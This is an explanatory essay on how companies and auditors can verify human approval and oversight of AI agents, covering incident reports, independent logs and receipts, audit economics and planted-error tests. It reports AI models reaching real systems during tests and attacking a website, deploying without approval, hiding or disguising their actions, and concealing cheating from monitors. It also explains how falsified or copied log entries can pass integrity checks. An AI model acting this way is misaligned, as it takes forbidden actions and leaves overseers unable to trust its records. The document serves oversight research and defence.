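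On 30 July, Anthropic said that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises in its own safety tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and identified four models that had reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). One of them had attacked a real company's website in four runs.

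Anthropic described these actions as misaligned, but said that the models had kept to solving the exercises they were given and had never tried to conceal evidence. If so, a grader who checked only whether a model had solved its exercise would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to search the transcripts to find the evidence. The models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully explain their actions. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked.

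Other cases took months to come out. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. During those months, a company that judged its agents by visible results would have found no problems.

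Agents also sometimes hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception, which METR defines as steps to avoid detection or conceal actions. We can't tell from the list how common such behaviour is, because it includes only cases that somebody found and documented, and would miss any that an agent successfully concealed. But it is reason enough not to accept an agent's own report that an engineer approved the patch.

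### Unforeseen routes and open ones

If an agent deploys a patch without approval, the running code is no longer proof of approval. The company needs to know whether the agent used a route nobody had thought of or one somebody knew about and failed to close, because the two call for different remedies.

Everyone who builds tests like Anthropic's exercises knows that a computer may be online, and the instructions stated that this one wasn't. The plan was right, but the settings left the computer connected to the internet. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests that ran inside its own isolation software. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through that software's boundary to reach something forbidden. Anthropic did find several incorrect settings that models had used, none of which led to an external compromise. Amazon's account of the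 Kiro outage, in which an employee had broader permissions than expected, would also fit this pattern.

In Xia's experiments, unsafe requests got past a checker by a route its designer hadn't foreseen. The checker was supposed to rely on evidence that an attacker couldn't influence, but one of its calculations used a figure that an attacker could influence. Attacks designed to exploit the checker's weaknesses got 87% of unsafe requests past it. After Xia corrected the calculation, attacks aimed at the new version still got 20% through. The original checker had been running exactly as planned, so comparing its settings with the plan would not have revealed the fault.

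Before each run, a company can test the actual system for routes left open, for instance by trying to reach the internet from an environment that should be offline. For the timeout patch, it could regularly try to deploy a harmless change without approval and confirm that the service rejects it. These tests only cover routes that someone has listed. Anthropic has added a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour instead of particular routes. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or aggressively probes the limits of its environment, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could also catch an unforeseen route if using it looks suspicious, but an agent that deploys an ordinary patch through a forgotten backup tool might not trigger the monitor.

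## Whether a record can be checked by someone who was not there

Anthropic could search its own transcripts to find the models that had reached the internet, but a regulator or outside investigator has only the records a company hands over. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them, and still worried about whether those models were reporting accurately (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The agents had also disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined (Hochberg, 2026, *Fixed or just hidden?*). OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but this is the company's account of its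 own logs.

### Writing a claim that an outsider can check

Zhao argues that many claims about agents are too vague to check. Before checking a claim, someone has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A human approves every deployment" might become "a named engineer approved every patch that the agent deployed to the payment service in March, before deployment, under version 3 of the policy". The auditor and the company would agree in advance to settle it using the logs from the deployment service and the approval server.

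The precise version of a claim is usually weaker than the slogan. In Zhao's email case, the firm says that a person approves every external email. The checkable claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, and it allows one approval for several named documents going to the same recipient.

A claim about every action can then receive one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*, if the records establish that at least one of the actions broke the policy. If the fault is a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete.
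- *Supported*, if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each one followed the policy.
- *Undecidable* in all other cases, with the auditor naming the record that is missing.

### Two histories with the same records

Zhao uses a simple model to prove which evidence a "supported" verdict needs. The agent and the team that runs it count as one party, which writes its own records and may sign them. This party can leave actions out but never logs an action that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's team can't alter those records. Zhao also assumes that if an independent writer logs an approval from someone's account, the account's holder gave it.

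A *world* is one possible history of the period, together with its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The central lemma is that if two worlds have the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Because the records are the same, the rule returns the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true. The lemma applies the criterion of proof given at the start to many actions at once.

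Suppose the agent deployed two patches in March, both with an engineer's approval, and logged both. Now suppose it also deployed a third patch without asking and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so the log alone cannot support the claim that an engineer approved every deployment.

The first of the three conditions Zhao draws from the lemma is coverage. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records, no sound rule can return "supported". The proof starts from a world where the claim is true, adds such an action and has the agent omit it. Financial auditors face this problem when they look for missing entries. They start from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and trace it into the company's books, because starting from the books would show them only what had already been entered.

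Approvals need similar evidence. For each action, the independent records must show an approval bound to that action and its arguments. If only the agent's log mentions an approval, the records could be the same even if nobody gave it. An independent record that omits the arguments has the same weakness. Zhao points out that a current IETF draft on agent identity management has this gap, because its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments.

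The last condition is that evidence that a log is unaltered doesn't count as evidence that it is complete. If the agent never logged an action, the signed entries and an outsider's checkpoint of them are the same as if the action had never happened, so the log passes its checks either way.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A company could meet all three on paper and still have a gateway that some actions bypass.

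### Why one exception is enough

At 50 deployments a day, the agent makes 1,550 in March. If the approval log is known to be complete, an auditor who finds one deployment missing from it can reject the claim that every deployment was approved, without checking the other 1,549. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match all 1,550 deployments to their approvals and also establish that no deployment went unlogged.

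Zhao's email case shows how the verdict depends on which records survive:

| Evidence | That email | The claim about March |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | none examined | undecidable |
| Agent, authorization server and mail gateway agree | followed the policy | needs the other emails too |
| A click in the agent's chat window, no approval in a complete server log | broke the policy | contradicted |
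| No approval in any surviving record, server log lost | undecidable | not supported |
| Signed agent log lists three emails, gateway lists four | fourth is undecidable | not supported |

In the last row, the agent's log passes every check of its signatures and hash chain, but the gateway shows a fourth email from the agent's account, and the authorization server has no approval for it. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log doesn't cover. Somebody may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain undetected, since nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. A person may also have used the same account. The gateway was independent and accurate, but it didn't record which program sent the email, so the auditor can't tell which of these happened.

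Only the third row, the email, contradicts the claim about March, and without it the claim would be undecidable. Nobody has yet tested how well auditors can apply the method. To test this, Zhao suggests planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields or entries, re-signing the shortened log and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### What readers miss in a single account

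The program that passes messages between a model and its tools, called a *harness*, usually also writes the record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept no such record, and three kept only an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. A second company's model also found no framework that met the standard.

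The researchers then ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, eight based on failures in real companies and six from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4, and did another 84 with GPT-5.5 using three of the harnesses.

One test of a hash chain used a harness called aider, altered to write false records during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false records.

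Records were also incomplete in runs where no one tampered with them. SWE-agent, another of the harnesses, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls were lost for this reason or one other in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A request for an engineer's approval could go missing from the record in the same way.

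Three language models then read the records. They named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the first 140 runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. A record of the history was therefore far more useful than the end state. But the readers were poor at noticing when somebody had changed one item in a record:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Likelihood ratio of "altered" |
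|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% | about 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | about 2 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | about 4 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the clean records. Claude did best overall but missed half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues used only kinds of alteration that a strong model couldn't pick out more often than chance when shown both versions side by side, so cruder alterations would be easier to catch.

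Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked outright whether a record was faithful, DeepSeek said no for eight of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also for 11 of the 14 honest ones. Both DeepSeek and Claude did much better with invented sentences, with Claude flagging all 14 and DeepSeek 11. A well-made omission gives the reader no false sentence to doubt, so the record could equally have come from an honest run.

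### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues solved most of this by keeping a second account, which they call a ledger. Any harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so their test environment logged every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed, in a place where the harness couldn't write. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It treated anything missing from the record as an omission, and anything in the record but not in the ledger as an invention or a rewrite.

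In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the GPT-5.5 runs began. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It flagged 15 of the 84, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in them. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

In an earlier test on records from the DeepSeek runs, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. It flagged clean records because harnesses write some legitimate text of their own, and the rules did not yet exempt all of it. Further exemptions reduced the number of clean records flagged to one, but the researchers wrote some of those exemptions after reading these records. A company adopting the method would probably need to spend time adjusting the rules to its own software.

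The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. An agent could use the same gap to copy a genuine "approved" from an earlier decision into the record of a later deployment. The researchers closed the gap by letting each ledger item match only one item in the record, much as a single-use number stops an agent from reusing a bound approval. The stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

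Recording both the messages and the programs helped when a harness falsified results for the model as well as the record. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the logged messages also showed a pass. The log of programs had kept the test's exit code, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs that had one.

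Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the test environment is honest. To check the ledger, they obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger. Not every provider keeps such copies. The ledger also couldn't confirm the content of a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes.

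For human oversight, the larger limitation is that the runs involved no real approvals. The researchers answered the confirmation prompts of three harnesses in advance. A ledger like theirs could show that the harness passed the word "approved" to the model, but if an engineer clicked "approve" on another server, the evidence of that click would be on that server.

### Who could keep the second record

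One candidate is a gateway that every action has to pass through. For the timeout patch, this could be the deployment service, which would log the hash of each program it installs. Another candidate is the authorization server, where the engineer signs in and approves a hash. The gateway logs deployments and the server logs approvals, so the auditor has to match the two logs.

Both usually belong to the company. That may be enough for an auditor who suspects the agent or the team running it, provided other teams control the logs, but not for a regulator who suspects the company.

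*Notarized Agents* would have the outside service that receives the action sign a receipt for it. Its protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. A signature on the token prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
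3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public append-only log.
4. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, then checks and decrypts the receipts.

Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds in the paper's tests. For the timeout patch, the cloud provider that hosts the servers could sign a receipt for each program the agent installs. Neither the agent nor the company could forge one without the provider's key. Only the company could read the receipts, but a regulator with the token could count them, which would make it harder for the company to hand over only some of them.

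The public log might still return only ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass its checks. A regulator who needs all of them would have to download the whole log, query several logs, or use one that can prove its answers are complete. The receipts also show only what the agent did, so the regulator would still need evidence of the approvals. The greatest obstacle is adoption, since as of May 2026 no service issued Sello receipts and services had little reason to start.

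Independent checks seem to be rare. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agents' activity, but only four clearly showed an independent validator. Companies may have controls that they don't describe in public, though Shi and DiFranzo deliberately picked detailed sources.

### Counting what should be there

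With a second record, an auditor can measure how much of the required evidence exists. Brömme proposes a coverage ratio:

C = M ÷ N

where N is the number of events that should have a record and M is the number of those for which the auditor finds a valid one. Several records of the same event count once, so three approvals of one patch can't make up for two missing ones.

Suppose the cloud provider's receipts show 1,550 deployments in March and the approval server has matching approvals for 1,545. The policy requires one approval per deployment, so

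C = 1,545 ÷ 1,550 ≈ 99.7%

Now suppose the auditor has no receipts and counts the deployments in the agent's own log, but the agent has left out the five without approval. The ratio becomes 1,545 ÷ 1,545, or 100%, so the agent has raised its score by hiding them. To avoid this, Brömme says that N should come from an independently written policy, a workflow specification or a gateway's rules, and not only from the log under examination.

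The claim was that an engineer approved *every* deployment, so a ratio of 99.7% doesn't confirm it. The five unmatched deployments contradict the claim if the approval server's log is complete. If the server might have lost some approvals, the records can't show whether the claim is true. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't prove that the evidence is complete, because a deployment missing from the provider's receipts is also missing from N.

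### When the second writer is not independent

Two logs are no better than one if the same person can change both. An administrator with access to the approval server and the deployment log could delete the record of an unapproved deployment or add a false approval, and the two logs would still match. Brömme therefore separates the agents that do the work from the staff and keys that produce the evidence, and suggests that small organisations use outside auditors or read-only observers.

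An AI auditor can be connected to the agent it audits in less obvious ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by their independence. In one example, a company's internal audit team uses a second agent to repeat the first agent's checks on invoices. Both agents use the same family of models and the same connections to the company's systems, and the second works from logs that the operator can rewrite. The paper rates this audit no better than letting the first agent check itself. The shared systems also give the two agents a way to coordinate and suppress a finding.

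Similar models may make similar mistakes. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice fools a model one time in ten, and fools an unrelated auditor model just as often. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both one time in a hundred. If the auditor is instead a copy of the first model, it might fail on the same invoices, and the rate at which both fail would stay near one in ten.

Separate companies can also agree to lie. A cloud provider that wanted to keep a large customer could sign a receipt for a deployment that never happened. *Notarized Agents* suggests looking for receipts from the other services a real action would have involved. This makes a lie harder to maintain, but it doesn't help if all the services collude or the action involved only one.

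Some actions leave no second record. An agent that changes a file on its own machine calls no outside service, so nobody issues a receipt. It might also use a forgotten backup tool that bypasses the gateway. Zhao accepts that even good evidence can't rule out an action that avoided every recorded path.

The company can reduce this problem by recording effects instead of requests. If the cloud provider logged the hash of the running program every time it changed, a new patch would leave an entry however it was installed. An outsider can thus build a history of deployments by repeatedly recording the end state. But if the provider checked the hash only once an hour, an agent could install a patch and remove it between checks without leaving an entry.

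### Auditing an agent that can hide evidence

Few auditors have time to trace 1,550 deployments, so many would check a random sample. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study whether random sampling deters an agent that can conceal what it did (*When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, October 2026).

*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model in which a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can take an authorised or an unauthorised path, and if it breaks the rules, it can spend effort making the violation harder to detect. The main result is that more inspection deters some violations but encourages the remaining violators to hide theirs more thoroughly. A falling detection rate might therefore mean that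 agents are hiding more.

A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why. An agent gains *b* by deploying without approval and loses 10 if an audit exposes it. Audits happen with probability *a* and always expose an unhidden violation. For a cost of 2, the agent can hide the evidence well enough that an audit exposes it only 40% of the time. Its expected payoffs are

open violation: *b* − 10*a*
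hidden violation: *b* − 2 − 4*a*

and following the rules pays 0.

| Audit rate | Agent that gains 2 | Agent that gains 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | violates openly | violates openly |
| 50% | follows the rules | violates and hides it |

More audits have led one agent to stop committing violations and the other to hide them. An audit of a violation now exposes it 40% of the time, down from 100%.

Gans and Holden find that even rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. Evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not learn before acting which actions the auditor will check, and the provider must be able to make the penalty large enough. For example, if the agent can't hide anything, auditing 1% of deployments is enough to deter a gain of 6 once the penalty exceeds 600. But if the agent can erase all the evidence and reduce its gain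 by only 2, it still comes out 4 ahead, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits. An independent record therefore helps to catch violations and also allows a small number of audits to deter them.

*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) also stresses that the choice of audits must stay secret until the agent has acted. If the agent learns that auditors look only at Monday's deployments, it can skip the engineer on Tuesday.

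A provider can change an agent's rewards as well as the penalty. If an agent gets credit only for finishing a task, and the worst penalty is losing that credit, it may do better by breaking the rules than by stopping. Gans and Holden therefore discuss giving credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem. An agent whose engineer is asleep would then have a reason to leave the timeout patch until morning.

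Hochberg reaches a similar result for training, where a developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. If the full reward is 1, hiding pays better than cheating openly when

d₁ − d₂ > c

where d₁ is the chance that the monitor catches open cheating, d₂ the chance that it catches hidden cheating, and c the cost of hiding. To find out whether a model has stopped cheating or merely hidden it, Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor with a second one that had no part in training. Suppose the first catches 10% of hidden cheating and the second 60%. If the model secretly cheats in a fifth of its runs, the second monitor should flag 10 percentage points more of them. If the same trick fools both monitors, they will agree even though the cheating continues.

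Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its model on agents working in a company. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs that penalised signs of deception. Some models still passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. But large gaps between visible and hidden results were less common under heavier penalties, so the runs don't show that penalties made concealment worse.

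## Whether planted errors can show that reviewers really review

Even a complete record kept by an independent writer shows only that the engineer approved the timeout patch, not that they read it. To find out whether the engineer reads patches, the company can occasionally submit a *planted error*, a patch it knows is bad. Unlike with an ordinary patch, the outcome then depends on the review. For example, the patch might set the timeout to 0.3 seconds instead of 30, which would cut off many payments. An engineer who reads it will probably reject it, while one who approves everything unread will let it through.

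### What a score can prove

An engineer who doesn't look at patches can't treat the bad ones differently from the good ones. Suppose the company mixes ten patches containing planted errors with ten it knows to be sound, and the engineer rejects exactly the ten bad ones. Tossing a coin for each patch would produce this result with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and rejecting blindly at any other fixed rate would make it even less likely. The result is strong evidence that somebody examined the patches.

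The company may also want to know how good the engineer is at spotting errors. If the engineer catches each planted error with the same independent probability *c*, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *c*ⁿ. A reviewer who catches half of all errors catches ten out of ten only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). One who catches 95% gets 59 out of 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, and anyone worse does so less often. So 59 out of 59 supports, at 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 95%. A single miss raises the number needed considerably:

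| Catch rate to show at 95% confidence | Planted errors needed if the engineer misses none | If the engineer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company also has to count how often the engineer rejects sound patches, because someone who rejects everything would catch 59 out of 59 too. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a similar problem in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Of the players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands.

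With both counts, the company can work out a minimum for the share of patches that the engineer examines. Call that share *e*, the share of planted errors the engineer rejects *h*, and the share of sound patches the engineer rejects *f*. At best, the engineer rejects every planted error they examine, which contributes *e* to *h*. Any other rejections are blind, so they hit sound patches just as often and can contribute at most *f*. Therefore *h* ≤ *e* + *f*, or

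*e* ≥ *h* − *f*

If the engineer rejects 80% of planted errors and 5% of sound patches, they must have examined at least 75% of the patches. This assumes they can't tell which patches contain planted errors before deciding whether to look.

Although a high score can show that people review, a low score shows only that any reviewing they do doesn't catch much. Anthropic's paid testers, for instance, may have read every dangerous command they approved.

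The result can also give a verifier the starting odds that a patch was reviewed, which the end state couldn't supply.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have long used this method. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

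In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. The planting rate was 2.9%. Screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and they learned immediately whether an item they had reported was planted.

Some planted images are much easier than others, so a screener can do well by luck. Buser and colleagues therefore measured the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that comes from real differences in performance. It took about 100 planted images per screener to reach 0.7, which is considered enough for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual recommendation is at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The results closely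 followed a standard formula for how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the old reliability. If 100 images give 0.7, ten images (*k* = 0.1) give only about 0.19. A company that ranked its engineers on ten planted errors each would mostly be ranking their luck.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those with higher scores on planted images were more likely to find the item, with the odds rising by almost half for each standard deviation in score. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would find 90% of real weapons.

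At the airport's rate, a company with 50 deployments a day would plant about 1.5 errors a day. One engineer who handled every deployment would need about 40 working days to see 59 of them. If ten engineers shared the work, each would need about 400 days.

### Why people miss rare errors

Airports also plant weapons because screeners hardly ever see a real one, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the first experiments on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

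There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say that research consistently points to a change in people's decision threshold. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, so they usually raise fewer false alarms as well. An engineer who almost never rejects a sound patch may therefore be reluctant to reject anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. If that also happens with patches, engineers who miss errors would often have opened the patch without really reviewing it.

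The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

Planted targets scattered through the work seem to do better, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays without raising noticeably more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When the planted displays all contained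 the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one.

Reading code is very different from looking for letters, but the second experiment suggests that planting only wrong numbers may teach a company's engineers to look for wrong numbers while they go on overlooking missing security checks. Planting also makes errors more common, so the score measures how reviewers perform when they expect planted errors. If the company stops planting after a month, their performance may fall.

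### What a good score leaves open

A catch rate summarizes many reviews, so it can't show what happened in any one of them. Engineers who catch half of the planted errors may be reading every patch and spotting half of the problems, or reading half of the patches thoroughly and ignoring the rest. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something close to the second pattern when Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts about company accounts for a wrong figure. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had an error, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer checks per draft on average. With people, too, even a 95% catch rate for March wouldn't show whether the engineer read the timeout patch.

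The score also depends heavily on what the company plants. Players of the browser game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine. They missed 52.5% of commands that hid an attack behind a familiar script name, even though the game showed the script's contents just above the prompt. A company could therefore improve its score by planting obvious errors. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, far more than in real work, so neither figure predicts how often developers miss threats on the job.

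Bad proposals that weren't planted may also come with a persuasive explanation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. An engineer might catch a wrong timeout in a patch that comes without an explanation, but accept the same patch if the agent confidently explains that banks are slow to respond.

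Reviewers may recognise the plants. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of planted images and judged that 24% contained visible artifacts. Scores rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but the data can't show whether the screeners became more skilled or got to know the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. An unfamiliar author or an odd submission time might reveal a planted patch. One remedy is to keep some plants in reserve. When the safety organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automatic check with planted attacks, it retested the improved version on a set that Anthropic had never seen.

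A reviewer who does well at one kind of review may not do well at another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of their agents' code still often approved some type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A good score on planted code errors is therefore weak evidence that an engineer reads the commands an agent asks to run.

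Finally, an automated assistant, rather than the human reviewer, may be catching the planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, the best of which caught 71. A human reviewer who copied that system's findings would score 71% without opening a paper. The same problem affects one of the measures that Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Anthropic's check still missed 7% of Apollo's planted attacks after improvements, so a company using it would stop 93% of such attacks even if its staff approved everything that reached them.

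Another of their measures comes closer to testing human review by counting how often people overrule planted bad proposals on decisions the company reserves for humans. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has yet run or published a planted-error test of the people behind the AI monitors at these companies.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests regularly measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch without help. It also says that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, but that conclusion requires enough decisions. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions on average, there is a 61% chance that 500 decisions contain no error to overrule. Planting errors avoids this problem because the company knows how many it planted.

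### Keeping planted errors out of production

A planted patch does harm if an engineer approves it and the agent deploys it. Airports avoid this by planting only an image of a weapon on the screen. After finding the image, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag might also contain a real threat. Anthropic likewise changed only the text its testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

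Changing only the display would not work with a bound approval, because the engineer would be signing a different patch from the one shown. A safer design would give the planted patch its own hash and have the deployment service refuse that hash even if the patch is approved. Whoever runs the test should confirm that the service refuses the patch before showing it to an engineer, and should keep the list of hashes from the engineers and the agent.

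An outside verifier also has to worry that the company might warn its engineers or quietly drop the planted patches they missed. An independent party could choose the patches and timestamp a hash of the full list before the test begins. The company then couldn't remove a missed patch from the list, or excuse a bad patch that wasn't planted by calling it a test.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who only see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they are told it contains no planted threat. An engineer who questions a patch could similarly assume it is safe after learning that it isn't a test.

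### Asking a second engineer

The company could instead pick deployments at random and have a second engineer review them without seeing the first one's decision. This tests reviewers on real errors, so the company doesn't have to plant dangerous patches that they might recognise. It can also catch a bad patch that is already running, although a review after deployment comes too late to satisfy the rule.

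This method takes a lot of work because real errors are rare. If 1% of patches are bad, the company would have to re-review about 5,900 to test the first engineer on 59 bad ones. At half an hour each, that would take nearly 3,000 hours. Agreement on the other patches is weak evidence of review, because an engineer who approves everything unread would also agree with a careful colleague about 99% of the time.

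The company also doesn't know how many errors the sample contains. Suppose the sample includes patches the first engineer rejected, and the second engineer finds ten bad patches, seven of which the first had also rejected. That suggests the first engineer catches 70% of bad patches, but only if the two miss errors independently. If both overlook the same difficult errors, the estimate is too high.

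Together, the AI systems in Litvak's study found 93 of the 100 planted errors. Someone who had only their findings would have counted 93 errors and concluded that the best system caught 76% of them, when it had caught 71% of all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Two engineers could likewise miss a security check left out of a patch, and their company would know only if it had planted the omission.

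Re-review can still find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and the company can then plant similar ones. Buser and colleagues likewise recommend that airports continue covert tests alongside planted images, because the covert tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs.
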